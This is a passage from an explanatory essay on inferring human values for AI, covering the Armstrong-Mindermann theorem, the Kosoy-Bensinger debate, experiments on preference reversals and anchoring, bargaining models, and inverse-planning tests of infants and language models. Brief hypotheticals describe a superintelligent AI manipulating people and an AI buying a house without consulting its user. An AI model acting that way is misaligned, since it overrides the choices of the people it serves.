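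Armstrong replied in 2019, in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, that an agent's preferences are an interpretation we choose for some purpose, not a fact about the agent. He compares this to Dennett's intentional stance, but we take that stance to predict what something will do, and the preference stance to find out what someone wants so that we can help them get it. The theorem shows that the best interpretation for one purpose needn't be the best for the other.

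Armstrong thinks that the preference stance feels like a discovery because evolution gave people machinery for empathy. We understand other people by treating them as versions of ourselves, which predicts them fairly accurately and takes little effort because we already have the machinery. A mind without it would find our explanations complicated. In the same way, people found it easy to explain thunder by saying that Thor was angry, although an angry god is far more complex than electromagnetism. Armstrong concludes that a superintelligent AI could predict and manipulate people perfectly while believing that they are fully rational, and that the AI "would not be wrong."

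Veedrac disagreed, writing that anyone who thinks Veedrac doesn't prefer a happy life to one of pure agony is factually mistaken. A temperature scale can give hotter things larger or smaller numbers, and neither choice is simpler, but some things are still objectively hotter than others. On this view, R is only a scale, and an AI should satisfy the preferences that the scale measures. Armstrong answered that a generic outside observer wouldn't describe people as having any specific set of preferences. This doesn't trouble him much, because people can define their preferences well enough using their own empathy and reflection. Veedrac then asked whether he would say the same of an observer who fully understood feelings and how the mind works.

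The comparison with temperature is good, but it depends on further evidence. Anders Celsius's original scale put boiling water at 0 and melting ice at 100, the reverse of today's scale, but heat flows from the water to the ice on either one. For preferences to work the same way, some fact besides the woman's policy would have to differ between liking fruit and hating it. Her feelings are an obvious candidate, and the theorem doesn't exclude them, because it assumes that the learner has only her policy. A learner that could examine her brain might find one mechanism that tracks how much she has enjoyed each food and another that turns her towards the smell of bread. Those findings would be much better evidence than her route home. Someone would still have to tell the learner to serve the first mechanism and not the second. Most people would readily give that instruction, but they wouldn't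 have got it from the brain scan.

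## What a person wants when their preferences conflict

So far we have assumed that the woman at the fork has one ranking of pastries and fruit, and sometimes fails to act on it. Bensinger doubted that people are this simple. He granted that they must be somewhat coherent, since they get things done, but he thought working out what a whole human brain wants could be vastly harder than working out what a coherent optimiser wants. How strong this objection is depends partly on how incoherent people are, which psychologists and economists have been measuring for more than fifty years.

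### Choosing a bet and pricing it

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 students to choose between paired bets. In one pair, the safe bet was a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot was a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average. About an hour later, the students saw the bets one at a time, imagined they owned a ticket to play each one, and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

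If both answers came from one utility function, students would put the higher price on the bet they chose. But whenever they chose a safe bet, 127 of the students put a higher price on the long shot. They rated these preferences as strongly as the others, so they weren't indifferent.

Two further experiments changed the kind of price and the stakes. The percentages below come from the proportions that Lichtenstein and Slovic report.

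| Experiment | People | Priced the long shot higher after choosing the safe bet | Priced the safe bet higher after choosing the long shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 173 | 83% | 6% |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 66 | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, real bets | 14 | 56% | 11% |

Careless answers would produce reversals in both directions about equally often, so carelessness can't explain the difference between the last two columns. Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. In the second experiment, the size of the possible losses affected only which bet people chose, and the size of the possible winnings affected only their prices.

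After the third experiment, the researchers interviewed 11 of the 14 students and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three gave in only when the experimenter showed them how he could use their answers as a money pump. The other two refused to change anything and insisted that their answers reflected how they felt.

Economists were sceptical. Grether and Plott designed the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. The reversals still occurred, as Collins and James (2015) recount, though James Cox and David Grether later made them less common. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also found reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

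A value learner given only the students' choices would conclude that most of those who chose the safe bet preferred it, while one given only their prices would conclude the reverse. Each set of data might look consistent by itself.

The French economist Maurice Allais found a different kind of conflict in 1953, and Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave 72 people a version of his test in 1979. The first choice was between 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second was between a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500. In the first choice, 82% took the certain money, and in the second, 83% chose the 33% chance of 2,500.

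The second choice removes a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options in the first, so by the independence axiom people should answer both in the same way. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, taking the certain money in the first choice implies that 0.34 × u(2,400) is more than 0.33 × u(2,500), and the popular answer to the second implies that it is less.

This isn't obviously a mistake. Leonard Savage, whose axioms include a form of independence, gave the conflicting answers himself when Allais tested him, then decided that one of them was an error. Allais thought the answers were reasonable because he believed certainty has value in itself. A learner that treats them as a bias assumes that Savage was right, and the choices alone don't justify that assumption.

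### Prices from a random number

In the reversal experiments, people at least had opinions about the bets. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) argue that people often have no definite value in mind even for ordinary things. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student said whether they would buy each product for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then named the most they would pay. Some of these answers could lead to a real purchase.

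Students whose numbers were in the top fifth would pay $56 for the keyboard on average, and those in the bottom fifth $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. They knew which they liked better, but apparently didn't know how much either was worth to them.

A lack of information about the products doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. In another experiment, 132 people listened to an unpleasant 30-second noise, so they knew what it was like. The researchers asked some whether they would hypothetically listen to it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. The first group later demanded about 40 cents on average to listen to such noises, and the second group about 60.

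Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Someone might think an average bottle of wine is worth between $5 and $30, and a rare one between $10 and $50. If she happens to agree to pay $25 for the average bottle, she'll want the rare one at that price too, and she'll keep her later answers consistent with the first. Her choices could then satisfy every axiom of rational choice even if a random number had determined that first price. Consistency is therefore weak evidence that a person had these values before anyone asked.

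Other researchers dispute how large and reliable the effect is. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found only very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. After a different group reported failing to replicate the original result, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) replied in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the blog Data Colada, that the new data were entirely consistent with the old. In an Amsterdam experiment, 316 people rolled a die to set their own first price for a bottle of wine, so they could see that the price was random. Those in the top fifth then asked only 7% more for the bottle than those in the bottom fifth, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People may well resist an anchor that is obviously random, though a social security number is almost as obviously random.

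Even a modest effect matters for a system that learns by asking. If a person would accept any price between $16 and $56, the first figure the system mentions may determine which value it learns.

### Fewer cycles than there seem to be

People are fairly consistent within one kind of question. In 2014 Syngjoo Choi and colleagues published an experiment in which more than a thousand Dutch adults each divided a budget between two accounts 25 times. They knew that only one account would pay out and that both were equally likely to be chosen. The exchange rate between the accounts changed each time.

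The researchers scored each person by how much the budgets would have to shrink to remove all the contradictions in that person's choices. Suppose a woman has £10 a day to spend. On Monday pastries cost £1 and fruit £2, and she buys two pastries and four pieces of fruit. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and she buys four pastries and two pieces of fruit. Each day she could have bought the other day's basket for £8, so she seems to prefer each basket to the other. The contradiction disappears if we count her as rejecting a basket only when it cost less than 80% of her budget, so her score is 0.80. The Dutch average was about 0.88. People with higher scores also tended to be wealthier, even after the researchers allowed for differences in income and education.

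This result doesn't conflict with the reversals, because Choi and colleagues asked the same kind of question 25 times. A person can be nearly coherent when dividing budgets and nearly coherent when pricing bets, yet show preferences that conflict between the two tasks.

Outright cycles may also be rarer than psychologists once thought. Tversky reported in 1969 that he could get people to prefer A to B, B to C and so on, but prefer the last option to the first. In 2011 Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober reanalyzed his data and more than 20 other studies, and argued that most of the results were consistent with preferences that were transitive at every moment but changed from one moment to the next.

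Suppose a woman spends a third of her time with each of these rankings: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. She ranks A over B in the first and third, so if we ask often enough, she chooses A over B two thirds of the time. She also chooses B over C, and C over A, two thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle, though she never had a cyclic preference. If the three proportions added up to more than two, no mixture of rankings could explain them. Most of the data Regenwetter and colleagues examined passed tests of this kind.

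This only partly helps Kosoy. A changing mixture of sensible rankings is easier to describe than a true cycle, but a learner that must choose one outcome for this person still has three rankings to choose from.

### Whether the brain has one scale

If the brain had a single scale of value, a learner could use it to settle such conflicts. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded neurons in monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while the monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. They used these choices to calculate how much of one juice a monkey valued as much as a given amount of the other. Some neurons fired in proportion to the value of the chosen juice, on the same scale for both juices and regardless of where the juice appeared on the screen. Many neuroscientists took this as evidence for a common currency of value.

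Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that the brain may have no such currency. Neural firing that rises with value could instead reflect attention or expectations about a specific juice. An animal can also learn which action to take in a situation without first working out the value of each option.

Even if there is a common scale, it may not measure what a person values. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) draws on research that separates *wanting*, which is like craving, from *liking*, which is closer to enjoyment. The two have distinct neural processes, and experimenters can suppress one without affecting the other. A scale that predicts choices presumably tracks wanting. Sotala tentatively bases his account of values on liking instead, because wanting without liking sounds more like a compulsion than a value. His choice seems sensible, but it doesn't follow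 from the neuroscience alone.

### Self-deception

Kosoy thinks that much of people's apparent irrationality is rational behaviour by people who are deceiving others, and that the deception extends even to their inner monologue. On this view, someone who sincerely says she cares about strangers abroad but spends nearly all her money on herself has coherent selfish values and a useful public image. Kosoy allows for a few exceptions, such as hyperbolic discounting.

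This could explain many conflicts between what people say and what they do, but it works less well when two of a person's actions conflict. A student who prefers one bet but asks a higher price for the other isn't protecting his reputation, and people don't gain socially by paying more for a keyboard because of a social security number.

Part of the reversal effect may still be strategic. In the first experiment, students asked on average $3.56 more for a long shot than it was worth, while buyers in the second experiment offered 4 cents less. Asking too much is useful when haggling, and the students may have done it here out of habit, though it didn't help them. But reversals remained when people named buying prices, and also in the third experiment, after long instructions on why honesty was in their interest. Some students said that they had looked at different things in the two tasks.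 One admitted that he had forgotten about his odds of winning when he set his price.

Even where Kosoy's explanation applies, a learner would have to disregard what people sincerely say they value and serve the values they were hiding from themselves. Many people would object, and some would say that their real values are the ideals they fail to live up to.

### Three towns

Kosoy's second argument doesn't depend on how much apparent irrationality is real. She argues that an approximate inference is enough where values are only approximately defined, because asking what something wants makes sense only to the extent that it is an agent. Incoherence makes values harder to infer, but the answer also needn't be as precise, and she expects the two effects to largely cancel out.

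The anchoring results fit this well. If there is no fact about whether the keyboard is worth $16 or $56 to a student, a learner that guesses $30 hasn't made an error. It can still be sure that the student prefers the keyboard to the trackball.

Preferences that form a cycle are harder for the woman. Suppose she is retiring and would rather live in her sister's village than on the coast, on the coast than in the city, and in the city than in the village. No ranking fits all three preferences, but three rankings each fit two of them.

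| Ranking | Choice it treats as a mistake | Best place |
|---|---|---|
| Village, coast, city | City over village | Village |
| Coast, city, village | Village over coast | Coast |
| City, village, coast | Coast over city | City |

Each ranking contains one error, and they are all about equally simple, so neither fit nor simplicity is a reason to choose one over another. Yet they give completely different answers about where she should live.

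The disagreement does little harm if an AI is booking her holidays, because she can go somewhere else next year. It matters more if the AI sells her flat and buys a house. Whichever place it picks, she would rather have another, and she can no longer move.

If the three places are equally good and are her only options, it doesn't matter which she gets. But with a fourth option, the way an AI combines her rankings can matter. Suppose that each ranking gives 10 points to its best place, 9 to the second and 0 to the last, and that a suburb near all three is worth 8 points on every ranking. Each of the original places averages about 6.3 points, so an AI that averages the points buys a house in the suburb. An AI that goes by the majority of rankings never does, because the village, the coast and the city each beat the suburb on two rankings out of three. We can't tell from her choices which method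 the AI should use.

A better reply for Kosoy is that a learner unsure which of three rankings to use should try a reversible option first, such as renting a home before buying one. This requires no more precision than she promised, and it would avoid most of the harm. But it only works if there is a reversible option that doesn't sacrifice too much. Having a child can't be undone, for example, and a powerful system might have to make many such decisions.

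### Bargains that nobody has struck

Bensinger thought this approximation missed what was strange about human values, and offered two pictures of his own. In the first, he contains many subagents. His values are whatever they all agree on, plus the result of an idealised negotiation wherever they disagree. In the second, he has inconsistent preferences and a complicated set of *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about what his preferences should be. These would lead him through a long series of changes to something more coherent. In both cases he is only approximately an agent today, but he doesn't think this leaves any extra room for error.

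Kosoy and Bensinger differ over what "approximately defined" means. In Kosoy's argument, what an incoherent person wants is like the outline of a cloud, which has no exact edge, so any reasonable approximation will do. Bensinger's argument makes it more like the answer to a half-finished long division, where a figure that is slightly off is still wrong even though the exact answer isn't on the page yet.

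Kosoy agreed that her theory might have to include composite agents explicitly, but she thought there was a case that groups of sufficiently rational agents end up acting on a single utility function. If so, a learner could find and pursue that function, and the result would satisfy the subagents because it would respect the bargain they had already struck.

But the outcome of a bargain can depend on which options are available. Suppose one part of the woman cares only about taste and another only about health. They have 10 points to divide, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree. Under a standard rule that John Nash proposed in 1950, they choose the division with the largest product of the two gains. Each part therefore gets 5 points, since 5 × 5 = 25 is more than 6 × 4 or 7 × 3. An observer could reasonably conclude that she gives taste and health equal weight.

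Now suppose that an AI finds a way to get three points of taste for every point of health she gives up. If it maximises the sum of the two with equal weights, it gives her 30 points of taste and none of health. Under Nash's rule, her two parts would agree on 15 points of taste and 5 of health. The single utility function described her old bargain accurately, but it would lead to a terrible result under the new conditions. An AI that was good at improving people's lives would change the conditions in this way.

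Kosoy could answer that her ideally rational subagents would have fixed their weights before they knew which options would arise, as Wentworth and Lorell describe. Weights chosen with such options in mind would give a better result than the equal weights in the example. But no such agreement between the woman's taste and health ever took place. To find out what they would have agreed, a learner has to work out the negotiation itself, as Bensinger said.

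Kosoy replied to the second picture that if a person's behaviour would eventually become optimal, the competence score g probably grows without limit, and the person has a sharply defined utility function after all. That may be true, but it makes her first argument less useful. If the end point of the woman's reflection sharply defines her values, an approximate answer is no longer good enough, and her past choices may be weak evidence of that end point. An approximate answer is fine if her values aren't sharply defined, but then we have to accept that the village, the coast and the city are all correct. Either reply is reasonable, but Kosoy can't apply both to the same conflict.

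Her reflection may also have no single end point. If she would settle on the village after talking to her sister first, but on the city after talking to her doctor first, neither the cloud nor the long division is a good comparison. Someone would have to choose the order of the conversations, and her current values wouldn't determine which order was right.

### What a cat would want

Bensinger's other example was a cat. Cats do some planning and pursue some goals, so a scientist might find the parts of a cat's brain that encode those goals and work out from them what the goals are. Bensinger thought it would be far harder to say what utopia would be for a cat. We would have to decide whether it involves making the cat more intelligent, or working out what it would want if it were, and then explain how to do that or why not to.

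A list of a cat's goals might include a warm flat, plenty of food, and small things that run away at the right speed. That sounds like a good life for a cat, but the list might also describe an overfed cat that chases a dot of light all day. The goals evolved for an animal that often went hungry, and they don't specify what to do once someone can satisfy all of them. We can't ask the cat either, because a cat that understood the question would be a different sort of creature, perhaps with different wants.

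Kosoy answered that the process may not make sense for cats at all. She sees the same difficulty as in the example. An AI has to pursue someone's preferences better than they can themselves, which is hard if imperfect agents have imperfectly defined preferences. She suggests that humans already think like an agent with access to an external computer, and guesses that consciousness plays the computer's role. An AI could then act as a better computer for the same person. This would be a bit like giving the woman unlimited paper, time and reliable facts about the three towns, and then doing what she would decide. Kosoy guesses that cats lack this kind of consciousness, so an AI would have no such computer to improve on.

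This is one of her more appealing ideas, because the person's own way of thinking would resolve the conflicts and the designers wouldn't need to choose between averaging and voting. As she admits, it rests on guesses about consciousness. It also leaves open a milder version of Bensinger's question for humans. If the woman's external computer were improved enough, she might become as different from her present self as the talking cat is from the original cat, and someone would have to decide when to stop improving it.

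### Removing the mistakes

Economists who advise governments face a similar problem, because they want policies to give people what they prefer, but a person's choices contradict each other. Many use what the philosopher Daniel Hausman called *preference purification*. They assume that a person has consistent underlying preferences, estimate how known biases distort her choices, and treat the corrected preferences as what she wants. For the bets, an economist might assume that people exaggerate small probabilities and are too afraid of losses, estimate both effects, and recover a utility function without them. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the biases belong to the planner and the purified preferences are the reward function.

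Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this approach in 2016, arguing that it portrays a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, although psychologists have found no such agent. In one of their examples, a cafeteria customer tends to take whichever dessert is at the front, cake or fruit. They then imagine another customer with the same feelings but with unlimited attention, reasoning power and self-control. There is no reason to think he would choose the same dessert whichever was at the front. He might feel more like cake when it's in front of him, and this needn't involve any error of reasoning.

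The interviews after the betting experiment suggest that each side is right about some people. The student who forgot his odds of winning said he had made a mistake, and correcting for it would tell us more about what he wanted. The two who refused to change their answers knew about the inconsistency and accepted it. If an economist purified their preferences anyway, the result would be the economist's idea of what they ought to want.

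A learner can correct the first kind of mistake if the person would accept the correction when someone explains it, without assuming that the person has an inner rational agent. This method is more modest and would leave many conflicts unresolved.

### Assembling preferences from smaller pieces

Armstrong's own proposal starts with those conflicts. In an interview on the Future of Life Institute's AI alignment podcast, *AIAP* (2019), he says the best place to look for preferences is people's mental models. For example, a woman thinking about going to the cinema might picture watching the film with a friend and without one, and judge one better than the other. He calls this a *partial preference* because the model covers only a tiny part of the world. It's still a real preference, and people have an enormous number of them.

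An AI would identify these pieces and combine them by rules its designers wrote in advance. By default, it would add together preferences about the world, such as wanting the economy to grow. Preferences about one's own identity, such as wanting to believe only what is true, seem more fragile to Armstrong, so the default for them is a smoother compromise that doesn't sacrifice any of them too much. The person's meta-preferences can override these defaults, within limits that ensure the process produces an answer.

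Simple addition can't settle the choice between the three towns. If each choice gives one point to the winner and takes one from the loser, all three towns finish on zero. The woman's meta-preferences might break the tie. For example, if she thinks family should count for more than convenience, that would favour the village. If she has no such view, the result depends on the default set by the designers, so they have in effect chosen her home.

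Armstrong aims for an adequate result, not an ideal one, and he thinks the approach would have failed if small changes to the rules led to disaster. He is also wary of letting people's values develop until they are fully self-consistent. Values pass that test by meeting their own standards, so a process could end very far from what the person originally cared about and still pass. He prefers a self-consistent result that stays near the person's starting values, though false beliefs will force some changes.

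This is a convincing answer to the objection that incoherence makes value learning hopeless, but Kosoy would have difficulty using it, because her f is supposed to be a short, natural rule and Armstrong's is a list of sensible conventions. The list might still be fairly short, but there is no reason to think that a different learner would come up with the same one.

### Asking why

Most of these methods treat a preference as only a comparison between options. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that they discard the most useful information, the reason a person values something. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. He can infer this without seeing how the cousin behaves towards scorpions, because it follows from other things the cousin almost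 certainly values, such as his health.

The rule he proposes is that the value of an outcome is its value for its own sake plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ).

In one of his examples, a woman called Miriam wants a flu vaccination only because she doesn't want flu. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that she values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes that the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. The vaccination raises her expected value from −10 to −4, so it is worth 6 to her. If she learns that she is immune, its value falls to zero, although her basic values haven't changed. A learner that had recorded only that she likes vaccinations would still book one for her.

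Knowing the reasons for a person's preferences can also resolve some conflicts. The woman may prefer the city to the village only because she thinks the village has no doctor. If it does have one, correcting her belief removes that preference and ends the cycle, and she moves to the village. A learner that knew only her three choices could not have discovered this.

The method helps less when basic values conflict. If she cares about her sister, the sea and not being bored, and has no settled rate of exchange between them, tracing her preferences back to their sources will lead to the same conflict. De Font-Reaulx cites what he calls overwhelming evidence from neuroscience that the mind computes expected value in a basic currency, which would supply the rate, but Hayden and Niv's criticism makes that less certain than he suggests. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open whether an AI helping someone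 who smokes because he falsely believes it's harmless should serve the wish he has or the one he would have if he knew the facts.

Sotala gives an example of a conflict that a whole country settled by considering the reasons behind a rule. American law once held that a landowner owned everything above his land, to an indefinite height. When aeroplanes arrived, every flight would have been a trespass, so Congress declared the air a public highway, and in 1946 the Supreme Court agreed. Landowners kept most of what they had wanted from the old rule. A list of their earlier preferences would have recorded their ownership of the sky but not shown that they might not mind losing most of it.

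### Whether values can be separated out

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues drew a more radical conclusion in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argued that preferences leave out much of what people's values mean to them, and that a utility function ignores the possibility that some values can't be measured against each other. They proposed aligning an AI with standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects have agreed on.

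A good assistant who noticed the cycle in the woman's preferences would point it out and wait rather than buy a house. This seems right, and it doesn't require settling what the woman ultimately wants. But the standards for an assistant surely include serving the client's interests, so a learner would still have to find out a lot about those interests. And once an AI can act faster than anyone can answer its questions, waiting for the client delays its work considerably.

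*Ah Motiva 2*, an essay on the idea of values, questions whether a person's values are a separate thing that a learner could infer. It claims that many other parts of the mind make up a human value. A friendship, for example, includes noticing the friend in a crowded street, remembering what she finds funny, and having skills that work better when she is there. If someone deleted all these "mere models" of the friend and left only a feeling of warmth, the feeling would probably fade, because it would have nothing to attach to. Even a taste for blueberries depends on eyes and hands that have learned to find them.

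If this is right, a learner can't find the values by scanning a brain for the component that holds them. That counts against any f that divides a mind into beliefs, values and a planner, but less clearly against a short f. A meteorologist can say where a hurricane is and where it's going, even though it isn't a separate part of the atmosphere. The essay also allows that a trusted note saying that someone is a good friend could preserve something of the value. Its firmest claim is only about humans as they are now, and it leaves open whether a tidier mind could keep its values separate from everything else.

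The essay's example of parliamentary government is harder to fit into a utility function. People who want a parliament want a certain procedure for settling new questions, including ones nobody has thought of yet, rather than a fixed list of laws. After the votes, an observer could construct a ranking of outcomes that matched the results, but getting that ranking beforehand might require simulating the debates.

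Some of Bensinger's meta-preferences seem to be of this kind. The woman may want to decide where to live by visiting the three towns and talking to her sister, and she may care about making the decision herself. An AI that predicted her decision perfectly and bought the house without telling her would choose the right town, but she would lose the visits, the conversation and the chance to decide.

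## Whether people and machines learn to attribute values

Nobody has settled how to define a person's values, but people routinely attribute values to each other, usually well enough for everyday purposes. If agents and values are natural concepts, machines that have to predict agents should learn to attribute values too. We can therefore test Kosoy's claim by studying learners as well as definitions.

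A correct guess about someone's values doesn't always come from reasoning about their actions, though. Suppose a stranger watches the woman walk past a greengrocer's to reach the bakery and concludes that she likes pastries. He may have reasoned from her route, using some version of Kosoy's general rule f, or he may know that most people like pastries. A language model that reads about her walk could also rely on the wording, since "bakery" often appears near words like "treat" in its training text. Of these methods, only reasoning from actions would work for a dog or a chess program.

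### What babies expect

In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward published experiments in which babies of six and nine months watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys until they lost interest. She then swapped the toys' positions. The babies looked longer when the hand repeated its old movement and grasped the other toy than when it moved in a new direction to grasp the same toy. Psychologists usually treat longer looking as a sign of surprise, so the babies seem to have expected the hand to go for the same toy. They showed no such expectation when a rod replaced the hand.

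György Gergely and colleagues had found a more general expectation in 1995. One-year-olds watched a small circle jump over a barrier to reach a large circle, and then the researchers removed the barrier. The babies looked longer when the circle jumped exactly as before than when it went straight across, even though they had never seen it go straight. Babies who had instead watched the circle jump with nothing in its way looked about equally long at both.

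The circles are fairly good evidence for the general relation between agents and values, because a baby can't know what circles usually like. The babies seem to have expected the circle to reach its goal efficiently, and adjusted their prediction when its surroundings changed. But this takes only a simple version of f, since the circle never acted on a false belief or gave in to temptation. It's also unclear how babies come to have the expectation. Liu and Spelke (2017) note that by the age of five, children attribute beliefs and desires by assuming that people plan for the highest utility, but they call the origins of this capacity an open question.

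### Running a planner backwards

Adults seem to reason in a similar way. In *Bayesian Models of Human Action Understanding* (2005), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum describe a model of a rational agent that accounts qualitatively for several of the infants' inferences and also fits adults' predictions numerically. In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), they tested the idea with animations of agents moving through simple mazes. For each possible goal, their model works out how likely a planner with that goal would be to take the observed steps, and then applies Bayes' rule:

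P(goal | steps) ∝ P(steps | goal) · P(goal).

Inverse reinforcement learning can serve as a psychological theory of how people infer others' goals. Baker and colleagues compared several assumptions about the goals agents tend to have and concluded that people's inferences were approximately rational.

Values include how much people like different things, as well as where they choose to go. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, gave 43 students 47 cards. Each card showed somebody's choice between bags of sweets, and the chosen bag always contained a sweet called X. The students ordered the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked X. Another 42 students did the same with electric shocks instead of sweets, and judged how well the person tolerated shock X.

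Their model adds up the utilities of the sweets in each bag, assumes that people are noisily rational with β = 1, and infers the utilities from the choice. In the worked example, each sweet is worth 1 with probability 0.6 and 2 with probability 0.4, so the mean estimate for X starts at 1.40. If someone takes X when the only alternative is A, the estimate rises to 1.51. If she turns down both A and B for X, it rises to 1.56. If every bag contains X, the estimate stays at 1.40 because her choice reveals nothing about X.

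The model has no parameters fitted to the students' answers, yet its ordering for sweets had a rank correlation of 0.98 with their average ordering, where 1 would mean identical orders. The correlation for shocks was 0.90 or 0.93, depending on how the model compared people's preferences.

The students might instead have counted simple features of each choice, such as how many sweets the person gave up. Jern and colleagues built a rival model with ten such features and fitted the features' weights to the students' answers. This model couldn't match the inverse model for sweets, but it needed only two features to do so for shocks, and a single feature was enough for 21 of the 39 students in that analysis. People may use shortcuts when the problem is harder, since the students also agreed less with each other about the shocks.

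These results support the general relation, at least for sweets, because knowing what people usually like doesn't help with an unnamed sweet. They are weak evidence about which planner people assume, because two other rules for turning utilities into choices gave correlations of 0.96 and 0.97 for sweets. In a further experiment, people didn't expect others to be perfect utility maximisers.

### One concept or one kind of brain

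People's agreement about each other's preferences is weaker evidence than it seems. Nearly everyone sees the moon as larger near the horizon because people have similar visual systems, but the moon doesn't change size. Armstrong and Mindermann's account allows a similar explanation of agreement about values. If people share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation, they will agree even if a mind without those assumptions would reach a different conclusion.

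A 1944 film by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel fits this reading. It shows simple shapes moving around, and most viewers see a drama about characters with goals and emotions. The textbook chapter *Social cognition* suggests that people may be unable to avoid attributing mental states in this way. If so, they would attribute goals even when goals were not the best way to describe what they saw.

An inborn assumption could still reflect a natural concept, because evolution is a kind of learner. An animal that expects a leopard to take an efficient route to its prey has an advantage, whatever its own brain is like. But our ancestors also had to predict each other, and Armstrong thinks that people do this with little effort by treating others as versions of themselves. A learner with a different kind of mind couldn't use that method. If the assumption is inborn, a million people who share it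 provide little more evidence than one person, because they all inherited it from the same source.

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, separate what may be inborn from what children must learn. They regard the tendency to give other people's welfare some weight as part of a universal human core. But children can't be born knowing how much weight to give to relatives, because some societies treat hiring one's brother as corruption and others treat it as a duty. In the model, an adult's utility function includes other people's utilities, weighted by general principles about relatives, group members and people in general. A child infers those weights from a few noisy examples of what adults do, and can then predict how an adult would treat someone neither of them has met.

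This resembles Kosoy's division between a short general rule and complicated particular values. If the model is right, the general form lets a child learn the details from so little evidence. But the paper tests the model through simulation, so it shows how children could learn, not that they do learn this way. The simulated child also starts with the general form, so the simulation can't show whether other learners would discover that form themselves.

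### Machines that learn by predicting

A machine has no human ancestors, so it can provide more independent evidence. In "Machine Theory of Mind" (2018), Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues made an early attempt to train a neural network to predict agents with different preferences and policies. "Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning" (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) describes how the network could extrapolate a new agent's likely policy from a few of its actions.

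This is closer to a test of natural concepts than most experiments with people, but good prediction doesn't show that the network had learned what the agents wanted. The network that Shah and colleagues trained from scratch predicted behaviour fairly well while learning almost nothing useful about rewards. Gelpí and colleagues also note that deep networks may solve such tasks with shortcuts. The 2018 result is therefore suggestive evidence for the general relation, but patterns of movement might also explain it.

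Most recent work uses language models, which learn from human writing. That writing is full of explanations of what people want, so a model may learn the concept of values from people instead of discovering it independently.

Their early successes could also depend heavily on wording. In one standard test, a person sees a bag labelled "chocolate" that actually contains popcorn, and the model must say what she thinks is inside. In 2023 Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the popcorn was visible, and GPT-3.5 still answered that she thought it held chocolate, which looks like pattern matching on text. The test concerned a belief, not a preference, and newer models have improved a great deal, but the result shows why a correct answer to a familiar story isn't enough to establish that a model can work out what someone believes or wants.

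### Three restaurants

Gelpí and colleagues tested preferences more directly, with an agent choosing where to have lunch. A Chinese restaurant and a Mexican restaurant are open, and the agent can see from the start that the Chinese one is. It walks on until it can see a Japanese restaurant, finds that it's closed, and turns back to eat at the Chinese one. A careful observer would conclude that the agent likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican.

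The researchers gave GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, a list of 20 possible descriptions of the agent's tastes. Random guessing would give each description a probability of 5%. When asked for an answer directly, GPT-4o gave the right description a probability of 1.2%. Asking it to reason step by step raised this to 11.9%.

They then used GPT-4o inside an explicit inverse-planning procedure. GPT-4o estimated what an agent with the tastes in each of the 20 descriptions would do next, and they combined these estimates using Bayes' rule. The right description now got a probability of 48.4%. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the agent took the same route, its probability was only 0.3%, which is sensible because an agent that loved Japanese food would have gone in.

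GPT-4o was therefore much better at predicting actions from tastes than at inferring tastes from actions. In this experiment, the model did the planning, but the instruction to infer tastes by reversing that planning came from the researchers. Across ten routes, all seven models tested gave answers that correlated with those of an ideal Bayesian observer when they followed the full procedure. None showed a significant correlation when asked directly or given a generic request to think step by step.

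A larger benchmark, with 300 scenes of people searching for things in a flat, gave similar results. GPT-4 alone inferred the right goal 34.0% of the time, GPT-4 with the procedure 67.5%, and people 74.0%. The procedure helped most when the person's beliefs had just changed, raising GPT-4's score from 2.7% to 80.4%.

Another test relied more on knowledge of ordinary human life. A woman called Alice likes Thai and Indian food, but in three scenes out of four she eats something else because she is ill or has few options. When asked directly, the model assigned 62% probability to wrong explanations, such as that she prefers plain or comfort food, and 5% to her true preferences. The procedure raised the probability of her true preferences to 37%. To get this right, a model has to know what sick people tend to eat, so success depends on facts about people as well as the general relation.

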